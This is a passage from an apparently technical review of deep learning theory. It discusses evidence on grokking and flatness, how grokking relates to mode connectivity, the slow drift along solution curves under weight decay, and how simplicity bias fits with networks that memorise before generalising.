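This second result is less convincing. A network that gets 60% right when guessing would give 10% is generalising considerably, so "necessary" in the title is too strong, and the text itself uses "potentially necessary". The penalty also works against the cross-entropy loss, so it may have disrupted training in other ways. Han and colleagues applied standard regularisation after removing the penalty, which could account for some of the recovery. They add that the delay they produced may not have the same cause as ordinary grokking.

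Flatness is not sufficient either. Scaling up the last layer can make a memorising network flat even by the relative measure, because the curvature falls exponentially while the squared weights grow only quadratically. The choice of measure also matters. In Cullen and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary curvature rose again after the networks generalised, while their accuracy stayed high and learning coefficient kept falling.

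Even so, the design is good because it changed one property while keeping the other fixed. The two explanations predicted different results, and one prediction was wrong.

### Where the findings bear on one another

The strongest link is between grokking and mode connectivity. If the training loss stays near zero, without spikes, throughout the delay before the network generalises, the training run itself follows a low-loss path from a solution that memorises to one that generalises, so no loss barrier separates the two. Grokking therefore shows that connected solutions in real networks can generalise very differently.

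The existence of a path doesn't determine how fast a network moves along it. In the two-weight network with loss $\frac12(uv-1)^2$, gradient descent with very small steps keeps $u^2-v^2$ constant, so the starting weights determine which point on the curve $uv=1$ the network reaches. (Simon and colleagues describe such conserved quantities for networks in general, and explain that they come from symmetries.) With weight decay of strength $\kappa$, this difference shrinks like $e^{-2\kappa t}$. The weights quickly get close to the curve, then slide slowly along it towards the point where $u=v$. Test accuracy doesn't change during the slide because every point on the curve computes the same function, whereas in a network that groks, the function changes as well.

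Gradient descent usually learns simple functions first, but a network that groks memorises its training data first and learns the rule later. Simplicity bias and grokking are compatible only if the solution a network learns fastest can differ from the one that needs the smallest weights. On modular addition, the rotation algorithm takes longer to learn than memorised answers but needs smaller weights. Lazy training can't produce this reversal, because the eigenvalues of its fixed kernel determine both how fast a function is learned and how large a weight norm it needs. A theory of simplicity bias therefore needs to specify which measure of simplicity determines the order of learning and which determines the final solution.

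The link between simplicity and connectivity is still a conjecture. Attri and Guth found that networks trained on true labels from different starting points largely agree on new images. If a shared preference for simple functions leads separate runs to similar functions, and if similar functions come from similar neurons, then matching the neurons should lower the loss barrier between the networks. The second assumption is doubtful because networks can compute the same sums with different algorithms, such as the clock and the pizza.
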